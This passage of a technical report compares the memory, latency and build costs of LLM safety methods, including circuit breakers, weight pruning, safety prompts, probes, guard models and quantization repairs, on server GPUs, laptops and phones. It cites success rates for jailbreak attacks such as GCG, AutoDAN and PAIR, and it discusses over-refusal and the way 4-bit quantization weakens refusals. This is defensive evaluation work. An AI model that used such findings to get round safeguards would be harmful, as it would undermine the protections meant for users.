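Si and colleagues used a finished circuit-breaker model for Mistral-7B, so the 1,200 seconds in their cost table probably came from Zou and colleagues, who reported the same time. The source of the 36 GB is less clear. Si and colleagues could not have measured peak training memory from the finished weights, so they must have either run the training themselves or taken the number from somewhere else.

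The training times for the larger models, like the memory figures discussed earlier, suggest that the recipe changed. One training step takes roughly three times as much calculation on Mistral-Small as on Mistral-7B. With the same recipe and hardware, the 1,200 seconds for Mistral-7B would become about 3,700 for Mistral-Small, but the table lists 2,040. The Mistral-Small run may therefore have used fewer or shorter examples. That could also explain why circuit breakers made the model no safer, in which case the result reflects the recipe more than the method.

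### What the 18 GB and 455 seconds leave out

Si and colleagues label the examples with Llama Guard 4, a 24 GB classifier. At the end of the search, they choose among partly pruned versions by safety and answer quality. They measure quality with a second judge, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits.

These steps can run one after another, so the procedure's peak memory is that of the largest step, not the sum. With both judges in 16 bits, the peak is at least 54 GB for all three Mistral models, compared with the published 18, 29 and 48 GB. At 4 bits, the judges would need about 6 and 14 GB, and another step would set the peak. Si and colleagues didn't test whether smaller or quantized judges would choose equally good versions.

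Evaluating circuit breakers also requires a judge model. Zou and colleagues chose their settings using test attacks from HarmBench and measured success with HarmBench's classifier model. A comparison of the two methods can therefore reasonably leave out evaluation, as long as it does so for both. But the omission would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the complete job will fit on a 24 GB card.

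### Which conclusions survive

Whichever table is right, pruning and circuit breakers add no measurable input time, and the uncached prompt more than doubles it (2.3 times in one table and 3.3 times in the other). Both findings also follow from how the methods work.

The 18 GB peak for the pruning search is also credible because it fits the earlier estimate for forward passes. The reported time of 455 seconds is plausible for one search, but it comes from a single team and excludes the preparation and selection steps.

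The paper's broader claim that pruning needs less memory than fine-tuning is much weaker, because it depends on the doubtful figures for DPO and circuit breakers.

### Measurement choices that change the result

**Allocated or reserved memory.** PyTorch, the software that most researchers use, takes memory from the card in blocks and keeps them after their data is no longer needed. "Allocated" memory counts only data in use, while "reserved" memory counts all the blocks. The card's monitoring tool gives a higher figure than either because it includes the driver's overhead. In the eight-card DPO run described earlier, the program held about 120 GiB of data but had reserved 196 GiB. The minimum memory needed is somewhere between the two, because PyTorch can release unused blocks when it runs short.

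**Precision and hardware.** Running a model in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the memory for its weights and can make prefill many times slower. Two cards with the same name can also differ. The 80 GB A100 reads its memory about 30% faster than the 40 GB version, which affects decoding speed.

**Batch size.** Azmat and colleagues timed models that correct another model's answers, in batches of 16. One corrector with seven billion weights took an average of 20.3 seconds per batch on Llama-3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. That is about 1.3 seconds of GPU time per answer, but each user waits the full 20.3 seconds. The measurement includes only the corrector's text generation, so the user also waits for the original answer.

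**Answer length.** Total time depends on both a method's speed and its effect on how much the model writes. Two examples from the training-free study, both on Mistral-7B, are a steering vector that targets flattery and DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers to make answers more factual.

| Method | Total time (s) | Output tokens | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.93 | 310.9 | 28.7 |
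| Steering against flattery | 14.39 | 500.0 | 28.8 |
| DoLa | 10.77 | 232.2 | 46.4 |

Total response time depends on the length of the answer as well as the time per token. Steering increased total time by 61% over the unmodified model, compared with 21% for DoLa, but added almost nothing per token. The steered model took longer because it kept writing until it reached the length limit, and its answers were nearly useless, with an average quality of 1.7 out of 10. DoLa slowed every token by 61%, but its total time rose less because its answers were shorter. On LLaMA2-7B, the same kind of steering made replies faster by shortening them.

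**Software and warm-up.** The same calculation can take very different times in a research script and in a serving program that batches requests and reuses cached text. The first few requests are often slower because the program is still preparing code for the graphics card and setting aside memory. In a fair test, researchers run some requests before timing starts and reset the peak-memory record after loading the model. Without that reset, the recorded peak may come from loading, as it probably did for LLaMA3-8B in the training-free study.

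**Average or slowest requests.** If a service sends one request in 20 to a reasoning guard that takes 6.7 seconds, the guard adds an average of 0.34 seconds per request. But 19 of every 20 requests take no longer than before, and the other takes 6.7 seconds longer. Operators therefore often report the time within which 95% or 99% of requests finish, alongside the average.

**What a percentage refers to.** The training-free study lists a "memory overhead" of 2.5% for both the unmodified LLaMA2-7B and one version of SEA, which edits the model's activations with stored matrices. This figure is the memory added during decoding as a share of the peak, so it leaves out everything loaded beforehand, including SEA's matrices. SEA's peak is 10.5%, or about 2.7 GiB, higher than the unmodified model's. Anthropic's 23.7% and 3.5%, discussed earlier, also have different bases.

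### Comparing at equal safety and equal over-refusal

Costs can be compared only between methods that give similar protection and refuse a similar share of harmless requests. A program that refuses every request, for example, takes no time to build, needs no graphics card and never gives an unsafe answer, so it would rank first in any comparison based only on cost and safety.

Over-refusal can make a method look faster because refusals are usually shorter than ordinary answers. If a refusal takes 20 tokens and an ordinary answer takes 311, each wrong refusal shortens Mistral-7B's reply time by more than eight seconds. Wrongly refusing one ordinary request in 100 would then cut the average reply time by about 84 ms, which is more than the Goal Prioritization prompt adds to the input time.

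Safety figures vary between papers as much as cost figures do, so they can't be used to match methods by safety. Three papers tested the same unmodified version of Mistral-7B on HarmBench requests. The table shows the share of requests for which each paper counted the attempt as successful.

| Attack | Zou and colleagues (%) | Training-free study (%) | Pruning study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 32.5 | 22.8 |
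| GCG | 88.7 | 78.0 | 53.2 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 76.0 | 45.7 |

The papers define a successful attack differently. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier and checked its labels by hand. The training-free study counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the pruning study also required Llama Guard 4 to flag the answer. The attack settings and requests probably differed as well.

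Even a method's effect can be present in one paper and absent in another. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 69.5% to 23.3%. In the pruning study, which used the circuit-breaker model released by Zou's group, the attack's success rate was 54.0% without circuit breakers and 55.7% with them.

To compare methods fairly, researchers need to test them side by side and adjust them to the same level on some measure, such as how often they refuse ordinary requests. Most methods have a setting that allows this, such as a guard's threshold, the share of weights to prune or the strength of steering. For example, Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes that stop the answer if the model's activations look harmful. They set the probes' threshold so that the system refused 3.6% of ordinary requests from real users, close to the 3.4% with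 circuit breakers.

At that level, harmful requests succeeded 11.2% of the time with circuit breakers, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe and 19.0% with a linear probe, compared with 80.6% for the unmodified model. These rates are averages over plain requests and four kinds of attack. The neural probe has only about 264,000 weights and requires no fine-tuning of Mistral-7B. Using it instead of circuit breakers would avoid the 20-minute build but raise the success rate of harmful requests by about three percentage points. The attackers didn't try to fool the probes, so the real gap could be larger.

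The pruning study allows one such comparison, between its own two methods. With both greedy and beam pruning, the model refused 46.0% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests. It gave 10 unsafe answers out of 600 (1.67%) with greedy pruning and 7 (1.17%) with beam pruning, a difference well within chance. In two other experiments, which appear to use the same settings as the greedy run, the count was 13. On Mistral-7B, the safety tests therefore don't show any benefit from beam pruning's extra 33 minutes of build time, although its answer quality was slightly higher.

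For each of the other methods, the study reports over-refusal at only one setting, and the rates range from 23.7% for DPO to 100% for circuit breakers. The study also tested pruning different shares of a matrix at each step, and between 1.67% and 7.5% of answers were unsafe. But it doesn't report over-refusal or build time for those runs, so readers can't use them to estimate either figure for a milder version of pruning.

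### A reporting template

A short table would prevent most of these problems. This one is filled in from the pruning study for greedy pruning on Mistral-7B.

| Item | Greedy pruning |
|---|---|
| Model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| Hardware | 80 GB A100 |
| Precision | Not stated; the peak suggests 16 bits |
| Peak memory in building | 18 GB; allocated or reserved not stated |
| Build time | 455 s for one search |
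| Other models needed | A 12-billion-weight classifier and a 27-billion-weight judge |
| Time for labelling, selection and testing | Not reported |
| Extra input tokens | 0 |
| Average input time | 34.7 ms (unmodified: 35.0 ms) |
| Time per output token and answer length | Not reported |
| Slowest 5% of requests | Not reported |
| Batch size and warm-up | Not reported |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 1.67% (unmodified: 22.8%), judged by Llama Guard 4 |
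| Success of jailbreak attacks | Not reported for greedy pruning |
| Over-refusal, JailbreakBench | 46.0% (unmodified: 22.7%) |
| Answer quality, MT-Bench | 6.96 out of 10 (unmodified: 8.07) |

Most of the missing timings would take little work to collect. If each answer takes about nine seconds, a developer can time 200 complete answers with the method and 200 without it in an hour on one card. The same run would give the time per token, the answer lengths and the slowest requests. Jailbreak tests take much longer, but a developer needs those results before deployment anyway.

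## What fits on a single graphics card, a laptop or a phone?

A developer who prunes Mistral-7B on their own graphics card needs 18 GB of memory, but someone who downloads the pruned model only has to run it. In a typical 4-bit format, the pruned model takes up about 4 GB, the same as the original.

A model that runs on a phone can need far more hardware to train. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a two-billion-weight guard model that runs on a phone processor. Fine-tuning it took 2.2 hours on four workstation cards. A round of reinforcement learning then took 4.7 hours on eight cards, with each of the 40 updates taking about seven minutes.

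### Building on one card

The table matches building methods to four common card sizes, using the measured peaks and the memory formula from earlier.

| Card memory | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | LoRA on 4-bit Mistral-7B, with short texts and small batches | LoRA on 16-bit Mistral-7B (15 GB before activations) |
| 16 GB | LoRA on 4-bit Mistral-Nemo; pruning of 8-bit Mistral-7B (estimated at 11–12 GB) | Pruning of 16-bit Mistral-7B (18 GB) |
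| 24 GB | Pruning of 16-bit Mistral-7B; LoRA on a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights (19 GB) | Pruning of Mistral-Nemo (29 GB) or Mistral-Small (48 GB); circuit breakers as published (36 GB) |
| 80 GB | Pruning and circuit breakers on all three Mistral models (up to 65 GB) | Full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B (116 GB) |

An 8 GB card has little memory to spare. LoRA on 4-bit Mistral-7B takes 4 to 5 GB before activations, which leaves about 3 GB. With gradient checkpointing, the saved layer outputs for one text of 1,024 tokens take 0.3 GB, so the job should fit. It may not fit with other settings, since the Portuguese 7B model mentioned earlier needed 15.6 GB with the same technique.

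Si and colleagues don't report peak memory for pruning an 8-bit model, so the estimate assumes that pruning needs the same 3.5 to 4.5 GB on top of the weights as it does at 16 bits.

The pruning search for Mistral-7B fits on a 24 GB card, but the developer has to quantize the classifier that labels the examples or run it on another machine.

### Running a model built elsewhere

Someone who only runs the model can budget memory as

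memory ≈ weights + KV cache + guard model, if any.

Qwen3-4B, for example, is a 2025 Alibaba model with about four billion weights. A typical 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight because it also stores scaling factors. The model has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so a 16-bit key-value cache takes 144 KiB per token.

| Item | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B in 4 bits | 2.26 |
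| KV cache for 4,096 tokens | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a guard model for phones | 0.44 |
| Total | 3.30 |

The 775-token Goal Prioritization prompt would take up 0.11 GB of the cache. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and a Galaxy S24 Ultra has 12 GB, so the total fits on either, although the operating system and other apps need memory too.

A running model needs more memory than its weights alone. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a current phone processor, the 4-bit MobileGrail guard's process was measured at 3.67 GiB, although its weights take up only about 1 GiB. The true figure is probably higher, because the measurement seems to leave out most of the weights. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights should save about 0.9 GiB, and memory use across the whole device did fall by that much, but the process measurement fell by only 0.12 GiB. Memory use across the device, including the operating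 system, peaked at 5.83 GiB.

### How long a device takes to read the prompt

At 100 tokens per second, a device takes 7.8 seconds to read the 775-token prompt, and at 1,000 it takes 0.8 seconds. Several recent measurements fall between these speeds. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B twenty times in a row on two phones, a laptop and a Raspberry Pi 5 (a single-board computer) with an added accelerator chip. The table combines their results with those for MobileGrail and with OpenVINO's measurements on an Intel laptop chip.

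| Device | Model (4-bit) | Input tokens per second | Time for 775 tokens (s) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro, fastest run | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,028 | 0.8 | 40 |
| iPhone 16 Pro, slowest run | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 506 | 1.5 | 23 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite | Qwen3.5-2B | 944 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite | LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 381 | 2.0 | 54 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 | 3.9 | 7 |
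| Intel laptop, built-in graphics | gpt-oss-20b | 1,060 | 0.7 | 33 |

The Snapdragon speeds include the time to process a screenshot, so plain text should be faster.

Two other results from Tummalapalli and colleagues are poor measures of hardware speed. The Galaxy S24 Ultra took 91 seconds to read 258 tokens. The researchers attribute this to the software, which they had set to process 128 tokens at a time to limit heat. The laptop's RTX 4050 read the same text in 2.0 seconds, or 129 tokens per second, which is slightly slower than it writes. Reading should be many times faster than writing, so the 2.0 seconds probably includes other work.

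The Intel chip also has a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor designed for AI calculations, which seems to process input in fixed blocks of about 1,000 tokens, however full they are. With Qwen3-8B, it took 1.5 seconds to read 500 tokens, 1.4 seconds for 1,000 and 2.7 seconds for 2,000. If the NPU does use fixed blocks, adding the safety prompt to a short question adds almost no time, and caching the prompt saves almost none. In OpenVINO's figures, caching made no difference at 1,000 tokens but saved more than a second at 2,000, which fits this explanation.

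On slow devices, writing the "internal thoughts" that the prompt asks for can take longer than reading the prompt itself. The Raspberry Pi needs 4.3 seconds to write 30 tokens, compared with 3.9 seconds to read 775. *lm-Meter* (2025) identifies prefill, the reading stage, as the main bottleneck on devices, but *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) found that writing took most of the time on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. Its inputs were only about 100 tokens long, and a long safety prompt shifts the balance towards prefill.

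### Context limits, heat and battery

The prompt fills 19% of a 4,096-token context, but many on-device setups have a smaller limit. Tummalapalli and colleagues set the limit to 2,048 tokens on all their devices, although the model can handle 32,768. The prompt would fill 38% of the 2,048 tokens. It would fill 76% of the 1,024 input tokens that OpenVINO allows by default on the NPU, and it would not fit within the 512-token limit that Ehsani and colleagues used.

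Phones also slow down as they heat up. The iPhone's writing speed fell by more than a third by the third run and settled at 23.7 tokens per second, 41% below its peak. Its slowest reading speed was half its fastest, so it can take twice as long to read the same prompt in a long session as in the first exchange. The Raspberry Pi's speed hardly changed over the twenty runs.

According to *MNN-AECS* (2025), phones can draw 8 to 10 W while running a language model. At that power, reading the prompt uses 6 to 15 J at the iPhone's speeds and up to 78 J at 100 tokens per second. Ehsani and colleagues measured about 50 J for a complete short summary by a model with 0.5 billion weights, and more than 300 J for one by a model with 9 billion. A large phone battery holds roughly 70,000 J, so reading the prompt once uses very little of a charge, but a hundred readings at 78 J each would use about 11%.

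Ehsani and colleagues consider models of up to about three billion weights fast enough for conversation on the S25 Ultra. In their preliminary tests, the models didn't run reliably on cheaper phones. The more compact of the two 4-bit formats they compared saved memory but used slightly more energy, because the processor has to do extra work to unpack the weights.

### Keeping the prompt in memory

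Prefix caching also works on devices, with tighter limits than on a server. NVIDIA's *System Prompt Cache* describes caching in the company's software for edge devices. An app turns it on with an option in its first request. Later requests must match the whole cached system prompt exactly, so even one extra space at the end makes the device process the whole prompt again. The software keeps a separate copy for each LoRA adapter, even if the prompt is the same.

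The cache exists only in memory and disappears when the program stops. If the phone closes an app to free memory, the app has to read the prompt again when it reopens. NVIDIA suggests filling the cache while the program starts up, so that the user doesn't wait for it on the first question. It recommends caching for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens and advises against it below 100, where the overhead exceeds the benefit. The 775-token prompt falls between those limits, but saving 0.8 to 3.9 seconds per request should easily justify the memory.

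MobileGrail reuses about 680 tokens of fixed instructions in this way and also keeps the results of processing earlier screenshots. Together, these cut the median time per check from 9.3 to 7.7 seconds with 8-bit weights. The time spent generating text didn't change.

### Guard models for devices

In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a guard model designed to run on phones. Meta compressed a one-billion-parameter guard model to 440 MB and reported that, on an ordinary Android phone, the compressed model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second.

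Small guards also miss many harmful answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared the one-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 with the seven-billion-weight WildGuard on 86 answers that people had labelled. Llama Guard caught 15 of the 27 harmful answers (55.6%) and WildGuard caught 22 (81.5%), though the exact gap is uncertain with so few answers. Half of the answers Llama Guard flagged were harmless, compared with about a fifth of those WildGuard flagged.

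*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested guards as small as 86 million weights and concluded that such guards are unreliable across tasks without further training. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) says that current guards have one to nine billion weights and take seconds on an ordinary processor. It proposes training much smaller classifiers on the larger guards' verdicts.

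MobileGrail is a guard that checks each action an AI agent proposes on a phone, such as pressing "Send" on a payment, and blocks actions the user hasn't authorized. The phone has room for only the last three screens, so the guard writes a short record of what the user has allowed and passes it to the next check. In one comparison, removing this record raised the share of harmless tasks that the guard interrupted from 20.5% to 35.7%.

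| Guard | Runs on | Violations blocked (%) | Harmless tasks interrupted (%) | Median time per action (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cloud | 95.5 | 7.6 | 5.11 |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit, long reasoning | Phone | 71.0 | 10.5 | 5.94 |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit, short reasoning | Phone | 71.4 | 14.3 | 4.70 |
| MobileGrail, 16-bit, after reinforcement learning | Workstation card | 76.2 | 15.7 | – |

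The paper's summary gives figures of 76.2% and 4.7 seconds, but they come from different versions of the guard. The version that takes 4.7 seconds per action blocks 71.4% of violations and adds 47 seconds to a ten-action task. The phone version is about as fast as the cloud model and keeps the user's screen private, but misses far more violations.

### What quantization does to safety

Most models on phones and laptops are quantized copies, and developers usually run their safety tests on the original. At 8 bits, the copies tend to behave like the originals. In the pruning study, the unmodified Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers 20.7% of the time at 8 bits and 22.8% at 16, a difference well within chance. The safety methods also still worked:

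| Method, 8-bit Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.7 | 21.0 | 8.13 |
| Goal Prioritization prompt | 0.0 | 60.3 | 7.23 |
| Beam pruning | 3.83 | 41.0 | 7.13 |

The paper reports the prompt's over-refusal rate as 60.3% in its table but 48.3% in its text. The table's figure is more believable because it is close to the 59.7% at 16 bits. Pruning left more unsafe answers at 8 bits than at 16 (3.83% compared with 1.17%) but caused slightly fewer refusals.

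Results at 4 bits vary much more. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights and estimated that 4-bit copies complied with 2.6 percentage points more harmful requests. A program that searched for refusal phrases had measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that seven of 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, refused roughly 12 to 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests, although the quality of their answers looked acceptable. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that 4-bit copies lost up to 28.3% on a safety measure in medical tests, and it recommends 8-bit GPTQ instead.

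Kaya (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Of three models with three to four billion weights, one became less safe at 4 bits, one became more cautious, and one showed no significant change. When given the first few words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

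Kaya then tested other changes to the weights. Shuffled or random errors of the same size as those from 4-bit rounding had almost no effect on average. Reversing the rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour, and halving them roughly halved it. The effect therefore depends on exactly how each weight is rounded, which differs between models and formats. Q4_K_M, a widely used format on personal computers, did not measurably change either model's behaviour.

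A developer therefore has to test the exact copy that users will run. The comparison should use overall rates, because individual answers are unstable. Even at 8 bits, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of Kaya's prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same. The tests should also cover more than refusals, because *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that refusal, deception and instruction-following change independently.

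### Repairing a quantized model

If the quantized model turns out less safe than the original, the developer can try another format or repair it. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repairs it using DPO, with the original model's answers as the preferred ones and the quantized model's answers as the rejected ones, and updates only the weights that matter most for safety. On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, this took 1.2 GPU-hours and cut the success rate of harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8%. Updating all the weights took 2.1 GPU-hours and cut the rate to 1.6%.

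The 42.2% probably reflects LoRA fine-tuning as well as quantization. It matches the figure for a copy that had gone through both, and the same procedure at 8 bits gave 41.7%. Much of the damage that Q-resafe repaired may therefore have come from the fine-tuning.

The repair runs quickly, but it wouldn't fit on a small card. Chen and colleagues used a LoRA of rank 2,048, which adds as many trainable numbers to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix as the matrix has weights. Applied to all attention and feed-forward matrices, it adds about five billion numbers. At 16 bits, these and their gradients would take 20 GB. The 4-bit model and activations would bring the total above 24 GB, even with an optimizer that stores nothing.

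*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines the repair with quantization, which many developers have to do anyway. It trains a simple classifier for each layer to separate the original model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It then chooses quantization settings that preserve the activations on harmless requests and push those on harmful ones back to the classifier's harmful side. The repair took less than 40 minutes for a 7B model on one 24 GB RTX 4090. Across five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, it lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

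In Q-realign's main tests, which used 8 bits, the damage to safety came from fine-tuning on data that was mostly or entirely harmless. These tests don't show that the method repairs a model made unsafe by 4-bit rounding. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) also builds safety into the quantization step and criticises Q-resafe for needing extra training data.

### The size of an update

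When a developer finds a new jailbreak, every device needs the fix. These are the approximate sizes of the files to send:

| Update | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 775-token prompt | 3 KB | 3 KB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16, 16-bit | 84 MB | 66 MB |
| All weights, 4-bit | 4.1 GB | 2.3 GB |
| All weights, 16-bit | 14.5 GB | 8.0 GB |

On a 50-megabit-per-second connection, the adapter for Qwen3-4B downloads in about 11 seconds and the 4-bit weights in six minutes. To reach a million phones, the developer would have to send about 3 GB of prompts, 66 TB of adapters or 2,300 TB of weights.

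A pruned model can also be sent as an update that the device applies to the copy it already has. Beam pruning changed 27 matrices in Mistral-7B, and those matrices hold about 830 million weights. Marking which weights to set to zero takes one bit per weight, so the update would be about 104 MB before compression.

Keeping an adapter separate from the 4-bit weights adds a little computation to each token. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights and quantizes the result again, any weight may round differently, so the new copy needs its own safety tests.

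### Choosing for an offline phone assistant

A developer might want to put Qwen3-4B in an offline app. The model has about 2.6 times as many weights as the one in the iPhone tests, so the phone would take roughly 2 to 4 seconds to read the Goal Prioritization prompt. Caching removes most of that delay after the first request, but the internal thoughts would still add 2 to 3 seconds to every reply. The prompt would also take up 19% of a 4,096-token context. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 would add 0.44 GB, and each check would add up to 2.5 seconds. Small guards also miss many harmful answers.

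Changing the weights before release is the better choice for a phone. LoRA on the 16-bit model needs about 8.6 GB before activations, so the developer can train the adapter once, on a 16 GB card, for all phones. The developer then merges the adapter, quantizes the model and compares the quantized copy with the original on harmful and harmless requests. Rules that may change can go in a short instruction of about 100 tokens, which the phone reads in about half a second. An update to the instruction is a few hundred bytes.

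These methods protect people who use the app as intended. They can't stop the phone's owner from removing them, because the weights are on the phone.

### Choosing for a small organization with one 24 GB card

Suppose a small organization runs Mistral-7B for its staff, who send about 200 requests a day. The model takes up 14.5 GB at 16 bits, which leaves room on the card for the cached prompt but not for a 16-bit guard with seven billion weights. The greedy pruning search also fits, but only while the service is paused.

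The organization has little reason to prune for speed. Pruning would take 30,000 requests, or 150 days, to save enough time over the cached prompt to make up for its build time. If staff rarely ask about sensitive subjects, the cached prompt is the simplest choice, and the organization can have it running the same day.

Over-refusal matters more if staff often ask about medicines or computer security. Both the prompt and pruning at least doubled it on Mistral-7B. A guard does not add to the main model's own refusals. At 8 bits, Mistral-7B and WildGuard each take about 7.2 GB, so both fit on the card and leave more than 9 GB for their KV caches and working memory.

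In the test by Abbas and colleagues, about a fifth of WildGuard's alarms were false, so the organization should let staff report wrongly blocked answers. It should also compare the 8-bit guard's verdicts with those of the 16-bit version, because rounding can change a guard's behaviour too. Staff would also have to wait for the complete answer before reading it.
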